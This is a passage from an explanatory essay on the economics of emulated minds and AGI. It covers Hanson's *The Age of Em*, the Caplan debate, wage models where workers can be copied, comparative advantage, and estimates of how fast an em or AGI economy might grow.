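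Caplan had already pointed out that employers who hurt free workers lose them, so this evidence from modern workplaces reveals little about workers who cannot leave. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time. He conceded that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. That favours Hanson, who has the better evidence about known workers. But Caplan is right that this evidence may not apply here, because nobody has ever observed a workforce whose owners selected it for docility from the whole of humanity and knew in advance what each member could do.

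Hanson also argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect good treatment for their copies or die against their will. This is a good reason to think that early volunteers would bargain, but a weaker reason to think that employers would keep the bargain, since the volunteer would be dead and the copy could enforce the promise only if a court recognised it as a person.

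### The audit of five pages

Hanson did not think docility mattered much for most of the book, and he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan limited himself to the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, and picked 23 quotations. Afterwards he lowered his estimate of how much was wrong from 90 per cent to 80 per cent.

Hanson went through the same judgements and got a lower figure. He set aside four quotations: two that he thought Caplan had misread, one that depended on the meaning of a word, and one that Caplan said he could not judge. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted 7 and rejected 12, or 63 per cent. Six of the rejections came from Caplan's picture of ems as robot-like. Without that picture, Caplan would have rejected only six of the 19, or 31 per cent by Hanson's count. Those six concerned cities, computer security, the sources of innovation and the share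 of income that humans keep.

On these numbers, about a third of the claims depended on who gets copied. That share fits neither Hanson's view that docility hardly matters nor Caplan's view that the entire analysis depends on it.

The sample of 19 claims is very small, though. Even if Caplan had drawn them at random, the share of such claims he would reject could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. But he chose the quotations himself and left out the physics, where he would probably have found less to dispute. The result also measures only how far one economist agreed with another, since nobody can yet check either of them against an actual em society. Hanson thought he and Caplan would make only limited progress until other professional economists joined in.

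### How far standard theory goes

Hanson wanted critics to judge him by the academic consensus, so his method depends on his knowing what the consensus is in fields outside his own. The dispute with Caplan was a small test of that knowledge. Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and posted a summary of about 1,600 words. The economic historian Bradley Hansen had no stake in the argument about the future, and wrote that he had no idea what an em was. He replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of the summary's statements were wrong and others were open to reasonable dispute.

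Hanson worked on the book for years, so it would be unfair to judge all of it by a blog post he wrote in the middle of an argument. But he drew on dozens of fields, and few readers can check more than one or two of them. McCluskey describes the literature Hanson used as relatively standard but often obscure. An author's tastes can also affect which theories he applies. Baum noticed that Hanson gave several pages to one of his long-standing interests, prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Baum thought Hanson wrote little about ems in those pages and mostly promoted using prediction markets today.

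Even a forecaster who applies every theory correctly may not reach a single future. The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in Washington Monthly that Hanson expects societies to converge quickly on efficient arrangements. Farrell sees only limited convergence in real markets, and thinks politics and people's preference for others like themselves explain it at least as well as efficiency does. He believes social scientists can identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, but cannot make predictions as specific as Hanson's.

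Farrell takes his example of another possible society from Hannu Rajaniemi's novels. Emulated minds are everywhere in these novels, but their masters use the same technology to reshape and break them, and exploitation extends across the solar system. Hanson puts markets first and lets hierarchy adapt to them, while Rajaniemi does roughly the reverse. The novels show that cheap emulation fits more than one kind of society, though they are not evidence that Rajaniemi's version would happen. Caplan himself, in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, praised the book as "hard social science fiction", meaning that Hanson tries to respect the known laws of social science as well as those of physics.

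McCluskey mainly doubted step 2. He was least sure that brains would stay so hard to understand that ems could live through many subjective centuries before anyone built software AI from scratch or drastically redesigned the ems. If engineers could freely redesign minds, evidence about human workers would be much less useful, however well Hanson had chosen his theories.

Another political scientist, Paul Musgrave (2016), noted in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em* that all evidence about human societies comes from the past, so theorising about the future can look unconstrained. He still thought that social scientists should do more of it, and that Hanson had shown what they could contribute, even if the details were highly debatable.

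Some details are more debatable than others. The 15 km limit holds for slaves as well as free workers. Predictions about em love lives and religion depend heavily on which people employers copy, and Caplan called such talk "silly" in his short assessment on Econlib. This objection applies less to Hanson's prediction that wages fall close to the cost of running an em, because cheap copying increases the supply of workers whatever their temperament.

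## Wages when workers can be copied

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagines an upload, or em, who works as a contract lawyer and is offered a copy of herself at someone else's expense. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, while the copy would start with none of these and have to find work. If she is neutral about there being more people like herself, she will agree as long as she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends mainly on whether its income would meet some minimum. When wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

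An upload lawyer who accepts low pay will keep agreeing to be copied until the wage for contract lawyers falls to her minimum. Other uploads may refuse to make copies for less than a good salary, but her copies can take the jobs instead. The wage therefore depends on the least demanding upload who can do the work, not on the typical one. Hanson expected many lawyers to lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rose, and a large share of those still working to be copies of one person. A trade that no upload has learned is safe only for a while, because lenders will finance copies to learn it if it pays enough to cover the cost of training.

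Wages could stop falling at a level where almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making. Otherwise they fall to subsistence, the level at which anyone living on less would become too unproductive to earn even that smaller amount.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting a copy's hardware and utilities, once copies of about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. This is a loose bound, since a worker could still earn 300 per cent more than she costs to run.

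Hanson also expects most differences in pay to disappear. Lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do legal work, but an em lawyer is as easy to copy as an em janitor. Pay would still vary enough to cover the cost of training. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he infers that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers would no longer be relatively expensive.

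### A small model

A simple model, devised here as an illustration and not taken from Hanson, gives a more exact idea of how far wages fall. It uses the production function from the law office example, with the level of technology fixed at 1:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

K is the number of ordinary machines and L is the number of workers, human or digital, who are equally good at everything. Making a machine uses up 1 unit of output, and building the hardware for one more digital worker uses up h units. In this simplified model, machines and hardware last forever and cost nothing to run.

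Investors can build either. An extra machine earns its marginal product each year, which is also the return on the 1 unit it cost:

r = α × (L/K)^(1−α)

An extra digital worker earns the wage

w = (1−α) × (K/L)^α

and since she cost h, the return on her is w/h. If either investment paid better, investors would build more of that kind until the advantage had gone. So the returns must be equal, and

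w = r × h

A digital worker's wage is therefore exactly the yearly rent on her hardware, which is what a subsistence wage amounts to for software. Putting the formulas for r and w into this equation gives

L/K = (1−α) / (α × h)

so w is proportional to h^α, and r is proportional to h^(α−1). With α equal to one third, the results are:

| Cost of a digital worker, h | Workers per 100 machines | Yearly wage | Yearly return |
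|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.46 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.14 | 11.4% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.53 | 53% |

If hardware becomes 100 times cheaper, the wage falls about 4.6-fold and the return rises about 21.5-fold, which also implies much faster growth. The wage falls far less than the price of hardware because when workers are cheaper to build, there are more of them per machine. Each machine then earns more, and investors want an equally good return on the workers they build.

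If the hardware cost h is very high, the rent on a digital worker's hardware, r × h, exceeds the wage people already earn, so nobody builds digital workers and copying has no effect on pay. Copying puts pressure on human wages only when hardware becomes cheap enough for the rent to fall below that wage.

These results don't depend on the number of copies. When h is 10, an economy with 20 digital workers and 100 machines pays the same wage as one with 20 billion workers and 100 billion machines, because both have five machines per worker. So copying alone does not lower wages if capital keeps pace and h stays the same. Wages fall when copies get cheaper, or when people make copies faster than they can build the other things workers need. The story of the contract lawyer concerns a single trade, where extra lawyers lower the wage because the rest of the economy has not grown to match. To extend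 the story to all trades, Hanson also had to claim, as he did in 1994, that the upload population could grow far faster than its total wealth.

### Land, energy and other fixed limits

The supply of land, minerals and sunlight is limited. Suppose such resources account for 10 per cent of the value of output. If the numbers of machines and workers both grow tenfold, output grows only about eightfold, and the wage and the return each fall by about a fifth. If both numbers grow a thousandfold, the wage and the return halve. In this case a growing population does lower wages, even if h never changes, and landowners collect more rent.

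A fixed limit also makes cheaper hardware more damaging to wages. The return on investment, r, first jumps, then declines as the economy approaches the limit, until savers no longer think further investment is worthwhile. If they stop when r is back to its level before hardware became cheap, the wage, w = r × h, has fallen by the full factor of 100 rather than by 4.6.

Hanson's own formal model comes close to this case. He announced it on a mailing list under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), and set it out in full in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together and an interest rate that stays constant under steady growth. Investors then drive the wage to

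wage = (interest rate + yearly rate of fall in computer prices) × price of a computer

The owner of a machine worker has to earn back the value its hardware loses each year as computer prices fall. Hanson assumed that these prices halve every two years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the machine would then have to bring in about 40 per cent of its purchase price each year. If both rates stay constant, the wage falls as fast as the price of computers.

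The same drop in hardware prices might cut wages five-fold or a hundred-fold, depending on how soon the economy runs short of something it cannot make more of. Neither figure measures how well an em (an emulated human mind) lives, because the price of what she buys, mostly computing, is falling too. The fall in wages matters more to humans, who need food and housing.

### How many tasks stay human

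Real machines are better at some things than others, and this helps human workers for a while. In Hanson's growth model, computers complement human labour at first and can become a substitute for it once they do most jobs.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) worked out when the change would come. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing a machine would need. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The tasks complement one another, so too little of one holds back the rest.

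When machines take over another task, output rises, and the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. But the people who did that task also crowd into the fewer tasks that remain, which lowers their pay. The gain is larger at first and the crowding later. Human labour stays scarce only while

K/L > Φ / (1−Φ)

where K/L is capital per worker and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With 10 units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91 per cent. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that much capital, wages climb ever faster until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. From about 83 per cent they drop steeply, losing around 85 per cent of their value. Workers in such an economy would have had their best years just before the fall, so rising wages are no evidence that the fall isn't coming.

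Saving works in the workers' favour, because more capital per worker raises the share of tasks that machines can take before labour stops being scarce. Korinek and Suh simulated this race between automation and saving in four scenarios:

| Scenario | What they assume about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They keep rising, roughly in step with output, which grows 2% a year |
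| Baseline AGI | Complexity has a limit, and machines reach it in 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Complexity has a limit, and machines reach it in 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but an endless supply of harder ones remains | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

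The periods of 20 and 5 years come from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, not from measurements of tasks. The wage results depend more on whether task complexity has a limit. If it has none, then with Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages rise forever as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which is the rate at which capital can grow in the long run. Wages rise fastest at 9 per cent and collapse above 18 per cent.

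When wages collapse in this model, with the same parameter values, they settle at a little over a third of their starting level. They fall no further because Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital always replaces one unit of labour, which is like keeping h constant in the small model. If replacing a worker kept getting cheaper, wages would keep falling.

Korinek and Suh suggest that task complexity may have a limit because the human brain has finite computing power. Even if machines could do everything, wages could still grow if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. But fixed resources can lower wages even when there are always tasks that only people can do. When minerals or land take 10 per cent of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

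Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower in 2030 than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster. This is consistent with a later collapse in wages, because in Korinek and Suh's model, too, machines that do only some of the work can raise the value of the remaining work.

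### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will be able to do any work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and feeding people are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because the economy couldn't keep growing if any of that work depended on a fixed number of people alone.

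From then on, an employer will pay a worker no more than it would cost to replace her with computing. If the most demanding work she can do would take C units of computing, and each unit could produce p units of output elsewhere, then her wage is p × C. This is similar to w = r × h, since both formulas set the wage equal to the rent on a replacement. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because computing used to replace her can't be used elsewhere. People in jobs that machines never take over earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise employers would replace them.

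The share of total income that goes to human workers falls towards zero. Restrepo uses estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. Even at the higher figure, eight billion brains together perform less than 10^28, while he cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 for all the computers in the economy. Hanson instead expects the share of income going to wages to rise. They disagree less than it seems, because Hanson counts the earnings of ems (emulated human brains) as wages, while Restrepo counts income from computing separately from wages.

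Restrepo also concludes that human wages in total would be higher than before AGI. A small group of workers who moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way would earn as much as they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already makes the best use of everyone. So they must earn at least as much outside.

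This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because the collapsed wage is exactly what workers would earn if machines could do no tasks at all. People today earn more than that because they work with machines that cannot yet replace them. Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no computing power, and his argument requires that computing and human skill be the only scarce resources. Workers in a real zone would need land, buildings and tools. If digital workers had pushed the yearly return on machines from 2.5 per cent to 53 per cent, as in the table for the small model, people in the zone would have to pay that much for their own machines, and their wages would fall too. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails when other resources are limited, but points out that the total of wages and income from those resources would still rise, which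 helps workers who own some of them.

Wages in Restrepo's model also stay above zero partly because he assumes that the computing needed for each task stops falling at some positive amount. Nobody knows how low that amount could be. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that it may vary greatly between kinds of work. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, often take far more computing than mathematics or logic. If physical work needs enough computing relative to what is available, people could keep doing it for a long time, and human workers would keep a positive share of income. Janitors might then keep their jobs longer than lawyers, as Hanson also suggested in 1994.

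Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if people know how to automate a task but lack the computing power. If computing power is plentiful but people lack the method, the wage for a skill drops suddenly when machines master the last task that needs it. Emulation looks more like the sudden case, because a nearly working emulation has little value. High hardware prices could still slow the change.

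In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) reviewed these and other models and called the paths of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive". Wages are at least as sensitive, since they can fall while output rises.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Many economists are optimistic about automation because of its record. Barnett (2025) writes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that average wages rose over the last two centuries despite massive automation, without lasting mass unemployment. According to the Noahpinion blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. Barnett doubts that this will continue because AGI could replace workers in every task, including the new ones.

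A common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade if each does what it is relatively better at, even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a digital worker can draft 50 contracts or check 100 sets of accounts, while a person can draft 2 contracts or check 1 set. To draft one contract, the digital worker gives up checking two sets of accounts, while the person gives up only half a set. The person should therefore draft contracts, and she will have work as long as digital workers have accounts to check.

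But her hour of drafting saves a digital worker only 2.4 minutes. If a digital worker rents for $1 an hour, nobody will pay her more than 4 cents an hour. If one rents for $500, she can earn up to $20. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases. It determines which job she does, but whether she can live on the pay depends on how expensive digital workers remain. Hanson's growth model also implies that wages could fall below what a human needs to survive if machines need less.

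*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no economic law guarantees humans enough jobs or pay above any threshold. Its example is horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant noted that about 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

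A reader of *What about the horses*, another LessWrong post, thought people would need more than a comparative advantage, because raising a new worker takes about 20 years and perhaps $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. An adult can ignore the cost of her childhood and take any wage that covers food and rent. The difference matters more for the next generation, since parents living on such wages could not afford to raise children.

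### If too few people agree to copies

Hanson's argument depends on some people being both good at their work and willing to make copies for very little. He admitted in 1994 that few productive people today would work at subsistence wages, but he expected lenders to look for the exceptions. The copies' lives might also be less grim than "subsistence" suggests. In *The Age of Em*, he points out that poor ems need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion, so an em's minimum could be lower than a human's.

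If only one person in 200 were willing, 1,000 scans would still produce about five. That may be too few, because Hanson's argument also requires enough willing copiers that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high, and five families of copies could easily agree to do this. In 1994 he thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Some trades would then have only one or two suppliers, who could charge well above the cost of their hardware until someone scanned and trained a rival. With 1,000 scans, his later figure, such agreements would be harder to keep, but only if several of the 1,000 could do each job.

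### What it takes to enforce a limit

A limit on copying can keep wages up in principle, but the higher it keeps them, the more profitable illegal copying becomes. In the small model, suppose a government freezes the number of digital workers when h is 100, and hardware then becomes 100 times cheaper. If the number of machines stays the same, the wage stays at 2.46. An illegal copy now costs 1 unit to make and earns 2.46 a year, so it pays for itself in about five months, while a legal investment in machines earns 2.5 per cent a year.

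Inspectors would also have trouble finding offenders, because they would have to know what every large computer was running. An em needs no housing or papers, and Hanson warned in 1994 that people might use cryptography to hide their copies. A rule that judges must be human is much easier to enforce, because anyone in the courtroom can see whether the judge is human. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could give workers significant gains, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

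Hanson preferred a tax on uploads and copies to a ban, with the proceeds going to those who lose from the change. He conceded that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. In the small model, a tax that doubles the price of a digital worker raises wages by only 26 per cent. To fully offset hardware becoming 100 times cheaper, the tax would have to be 99 times the hardware's new price, which would create a strong incentive to evade it.

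### Copies that sell for more than they cost

Even without collusion, the price of em labour could stay above the cost of hardware. Training the first em for a job may be expensive, but copying her is cheap. Software is also expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and Hanson expected em labour to be priced like software, well above the cost of one more copy, so that whoever paid for the training could recover that cost. Some families of copies might control their numbers centrally to protect the price.

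The mark-up depends on how many copies share the training cost. If training costs $10 million and a million copies do the job, each has to bring in only $10 extra over her career. With 1,000 copies the figure is $10,000, and with 20 it is $500,000. The mark-up would be negligible in common jobs, but in rare specialities it could be most of what employers pay. The copy who does the work might receive little of it, because her family or its lenders paid for the training.

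## How fast the economy would grow

Cheap copying would affect growth as well as wages. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, whereas the world economy today doubles about every 15 years, which is growth of 4.7 per cent a year. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson bases his estimate on the trend in growth rates over human history and on the time today's factories take to produce their own mass. The two methods use different data, so their agreement would be strong evidence if each were sound.

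### The trend from foraging to industry

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He divided history into growth modes, long periods when output doubles at a steady rate. A faster mode begins as a sector inside the old economy, too small to affect total output. Most fast-growing sectors slow down once they are limited by the size of the surrounding economy, but a very few change that economy so thoroughly that the rest of it speeds up to match.

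In a May 2000 revision, Hanson preferred a fit with three human growth modes. He put the growth of animal brains before them for comparison, although brain size does not measure economic output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

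The figure for industry is well below 15 years because, in this fit, the world is still slowly changing from farming to industry. Industry overtakes farming only in 2020.

Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each speed-up factor gives a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Based on past eras, he also thinks the next one would last only a year or two. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would still experience that as one or two thousand years.

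The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponential curves, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. This version splits the period since 1730 into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. The next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years, and four years would give governments time to pass many laws before the economy doubled.

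Hanson tested both fits by using only data up to 1900 to predict twentieth-century growth. Output grew 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the four-curve fit and 22-fold from his preferred fit, though the preferred fit gave almost the same doubling time for industry as it did with the full data. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. His own dates for the next transition ranged from 1963, which had already passed, to 2162, depending on the fit and on which feature of past eras he expected to repeat. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

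### How good the early figures are

Nobody recorded the output of foragers or early farmers, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population, using a relation between population growth and income per person that seems to hold when people are poor. For the foraging era, Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people in two million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two estimates alone imply a doubling about every 220,000 years, very close to the fitted rate for the whole era.

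An error of a third in that rate would change the next doubling time by only days. It would matter more if forager numbers had not grown steadily, because then there would be no foraging mode to compare with the others. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson described the data on animals, foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor".

A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objected more generally that any curve, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if the analyst allows for errors without specifying how they behave. The participant doubted that sophisticated mathematics could get much more out of such bad data than a verbal argument could.

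The same history can look like one long acceleration instead of a few jumps. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a post that also uses DeLong's estimates, successive doublings of output since the year 0 took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. A curve that keeps accelerating like this reaches infinite output at a definite date. Hanson's best-fitting curve of this type reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, so he had some reason to prefer modes. But if growth accelerates steadily, there is no "next mode" and no reason to single out a doubling time of two weeks.

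*Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on why growth took off in the Industrial Revolution. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly from 1750, which should have made land scarcer and driven up rents. Rents stayed nearly flat, so the economy must have come to depend less on land, most likely because coal and steam power replaced wood, animals and fields as sources of energy. On this account, growth sped up because it was no longer limited by land, which people could not make more of. Human labour is a similar limit today, and digital minds would remove it. This causal explanation is a better argument for faster growth than the ratios between three eras, but it cannot be used to estimate how fast the economy would grow.

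### How long a factory takes to copy itself

If a factory can make its own mass in goods in a few weeks, and factories can also make the workers, then perhaps the whole economy can double in a few weeks.

However, a factory that produces its own mass in products has not produced a second factory. A steel mill can produce its weight in steel, but a second mill also needs motors, control systems, a building and a power supply, which other industries make at their own pace. A reader of Hanson's post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias gave the example of a factory that produces a copy of itself whenever a human pushes a button. The reader argued that the number of factories would eventually grow only as fast as the number of people available to push buttons.

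The researcher Damon Binder has tried to account for all the inputs at once in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. One of his measures is payback time, which is how long an industry takes to produce enough to repay the capital it uses. Payback time is about 19 days for machine shops and about 29 days for makers of machine tools. It would be about a year and a half for an electricity industry built from solar panels.

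Hanson's estimate of a few weeks is therefore about right for a machine shop. For the whole economy, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports Binder's result as a doubling roughly once a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives the same figure for fully automated robot factories that use current physical technology. Both estimates assume that machines can do all the work people do now, and both could be too fast if some input is especially slow to expand. One commenter on Binder's first post thought chip production might be that input, because it is very complex and has long lead times, though perhaps only after the fourth doubling.

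New physical technology could shorten these times. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a later stage in which very small machines assemble things at a tiny scale. Caplan wrote on Econlib that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month, because there were too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him to name one that no amount of technological progress could double in a year. This is a fair challenge to the word "never". But Hanson's estimate was attractive because it was inferred from how today's factories work, and a doubling time based on technology that nobody has built lacks that basis.

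Energy would limit monthly doubling even with such technology. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 9,000 times as much. If energy use rose in step with output, 13 monthly doublings of today's economy would need nearly all of that sunlight. Ems could put off this limit by computing more efficiently, but only for a few more doublings unless efficiency also doubled every month or so. Hanson's short era of a year or two is consistent with this limit.

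### Growth when firms can build workers

The economy could grow faster if the return on investment stayed high however much people invested. Growth would then depend on how much wealth they had to invest. Today the return falls because firms can add machines quickly but the number of workers grows slowly, so each new machine adds less to output. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) argues that this keeps the economy in its slow mode, because people stop investing when the return falls to the level at which they would rather spend the money now.

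Digital workers could keep it high, because firms could build workers and machines together. Let K be the value of all capital, including digital workers, and r the yearly return on it. If human labour has become negligible, output is r × K. If owners save a fraction s of this and invest it, capital grows by s × r × K each year, so

growth rate = s × r

The economy would grow at the yearly return on capital multiplied by the share of income that owners save (less whatever capital wears out). In the equal-returns model used above for wages, the yearly return was 2.5, 11.4 or 53 per cent, depending on what a digital worker cost to build. If owners saved half their income, the economy would double in about 56, 12 or 2.6 years.

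Doubling every month requires s × r to be about 830 per cent a year. Even if owners saved everything, their capital would have to earn back its cost in about six weeks. In the same model, a digital worker would then have to cost about a sixtieth as much as one ordinary machine. Cheap copying alone is therefore not enough for monthly doubling, because all capital, including machines and buildings, has to be cheap relative to what it produces.

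A calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* seems to show this is possible, but it holds only while robots are scarce. A robot that works nearly around the clock at $30 an hour produces about $260,000 a year, so if it costs $30,000 to make, it pays for itself in six weeks. The $30 is what human labour costs now. As robots became common, an hour of their work would be worth less, for the same reason that wages fall when people can copy workers, and the payback would take longer. The calculation is still a good reason to expect a rush to build the first robots.

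Hanson rejects the idea that growth would be fast because ems think quickly. A fast em costs about as much per task as a slow one, so speed alone should not add much to growth.

### Hanson's formal model

In "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", usually dated to 2001, Hanson worked out what machine labour would do to growth in a standard economic model. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

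where A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour can be human or machine. In this model, computers first complement human labour and later replace it. The change comes once computers are so cheap that a machine worker is as good an investment as any other computer, and owners then build as many as the economy can use.

In both periods, the growth rate is

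g = (a + α × n + γ × p) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the rate at which general technology improves, n is human population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set a at 1 per cent, n at 1.5 per cent and β at 0.5, with computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. Before machine workers, α is 0.25 and γ is 0.02, and the formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year. When machines replace human labour, its 0.25 moves from α to γ. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, a doubling every 18 months.

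The change in the top of the fraction raises growth about fivefold, because falling computer prices now make all labour cheaper. The bottom shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23 because more of the economy's inputs can grow along with output, and this roughly doubles growth again.

Hanson also relaxed the assumption that machines take over every job at once. He ranked jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. If this advantage is three times as great at the 75th percentile of the ranking as at the 25th, machines could go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years. This requires computer prices to halve every two years and output per person to grow by an average of 22 per cent a year over that period.

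The results depend heavily on the inputs. Raising the three exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time from 18 months to less than six months. If computer prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth after the change would be about 25 per cent a year and the economy would double in a little under three years. Hanson called his estimates conservative because he mostly assumed that faster growth would not speed up technical progress, and that doubling all inputs would yield less than twice the output. But capital in the model never wears out and is ready for use the moment someone pays for it. A delay of a few months in building a power station would matter far more in an economy that doubles every month than in one that doubles every 15 years.

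In Hanson's main calculation, the economy doubles every 18 months, even with instant factories. The estimate in *The Age of Em* of a doubling every few weeks therefore depends on the historical trend or the factory argument.

### Tasks that do not get cheaper

Economists who doubt that growth will explode mostly point to bottlenecks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin from a simple model in which machines take over a rising share of tasks. In a draft of the same paper, the long-run growth rate of output per worker is

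g / (1 − α)

where g is the rate of technical progress and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. With g at 1 per cent, growth is 1.5 per cent when α is one third, 2 per cent when it is one half and 10 per cent when it is nine tenths. The difficulty is that machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, while growth rates and capital's share of income have been fairly stable. Something must have offset the effect of automation.

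The offsetting force may be that automated tasks become cheap and people then spend a smaller share of their income on them. An economy with only two tasks shows how this works:

Y = 1 / (0.5/x1 + 0.5/x2)

Here x1 and x2 are the amounts of each task that get done, and both start at 1, so output is 1. If machines make the first task ten times as plentiful, output rises to 1.8. If they make it unlimited, the term 0.5/x1 falls to zero and output rises to 2. Making half of all tasks unlimited only doubles output because each unit of output still needs the other half.

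The result depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula above. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the kind Hanson used. If the elasticity is infinite, either task can fully replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when the first task becomes 100 times as plentiful | Limit as it becomes unlimited |
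|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| Infinite | 50.5 | none |

Hanson's model therefore assumes that bottlenecks are weak. When he reserved some jobs for humans, so that human labour kept an exponent of 0.05 instead of zero, the economy's doubling time rose only from 18 months to 27. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, if humans kept 5 per cent of tasks, automating the rest could raise output to at most 20 times its original level.

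A ceiling of 20 is still very high. With an elasticity of 0.5, making a share S of tasks free multiplies output by 1/(1 − S). That is a factor of 1.1 for a tenth of tasks, 10 for nine tenths and 100 for 99 per cent. An economy that became ten times larger over 20 years would grow 12 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Bottlenecks are a strong argument against endless explosive growth while some tasks remain hard to automate, but they allow a large, temporary boom as machines take over the last few tasks. According to Ruan, the economist Charles Jones contrasts explosive and bottleneck-limited futures in a 2026 paper.

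Bottlenecks in mental work matter least with brain emulation, since an em can do any mental task that a person can. The remaining bottlenecks would be physical, such as ore, electricity and chip factories, or legal, such as planning permission and jobs that the law reserves for humans. Hanson assumes competitive, lightly regulated markets, which excludes most of the legal bottlenecks. But a country that took two years to approve each power station could not double its electricity supply every month, however many engineers it could copy.

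### Research that speeds up research

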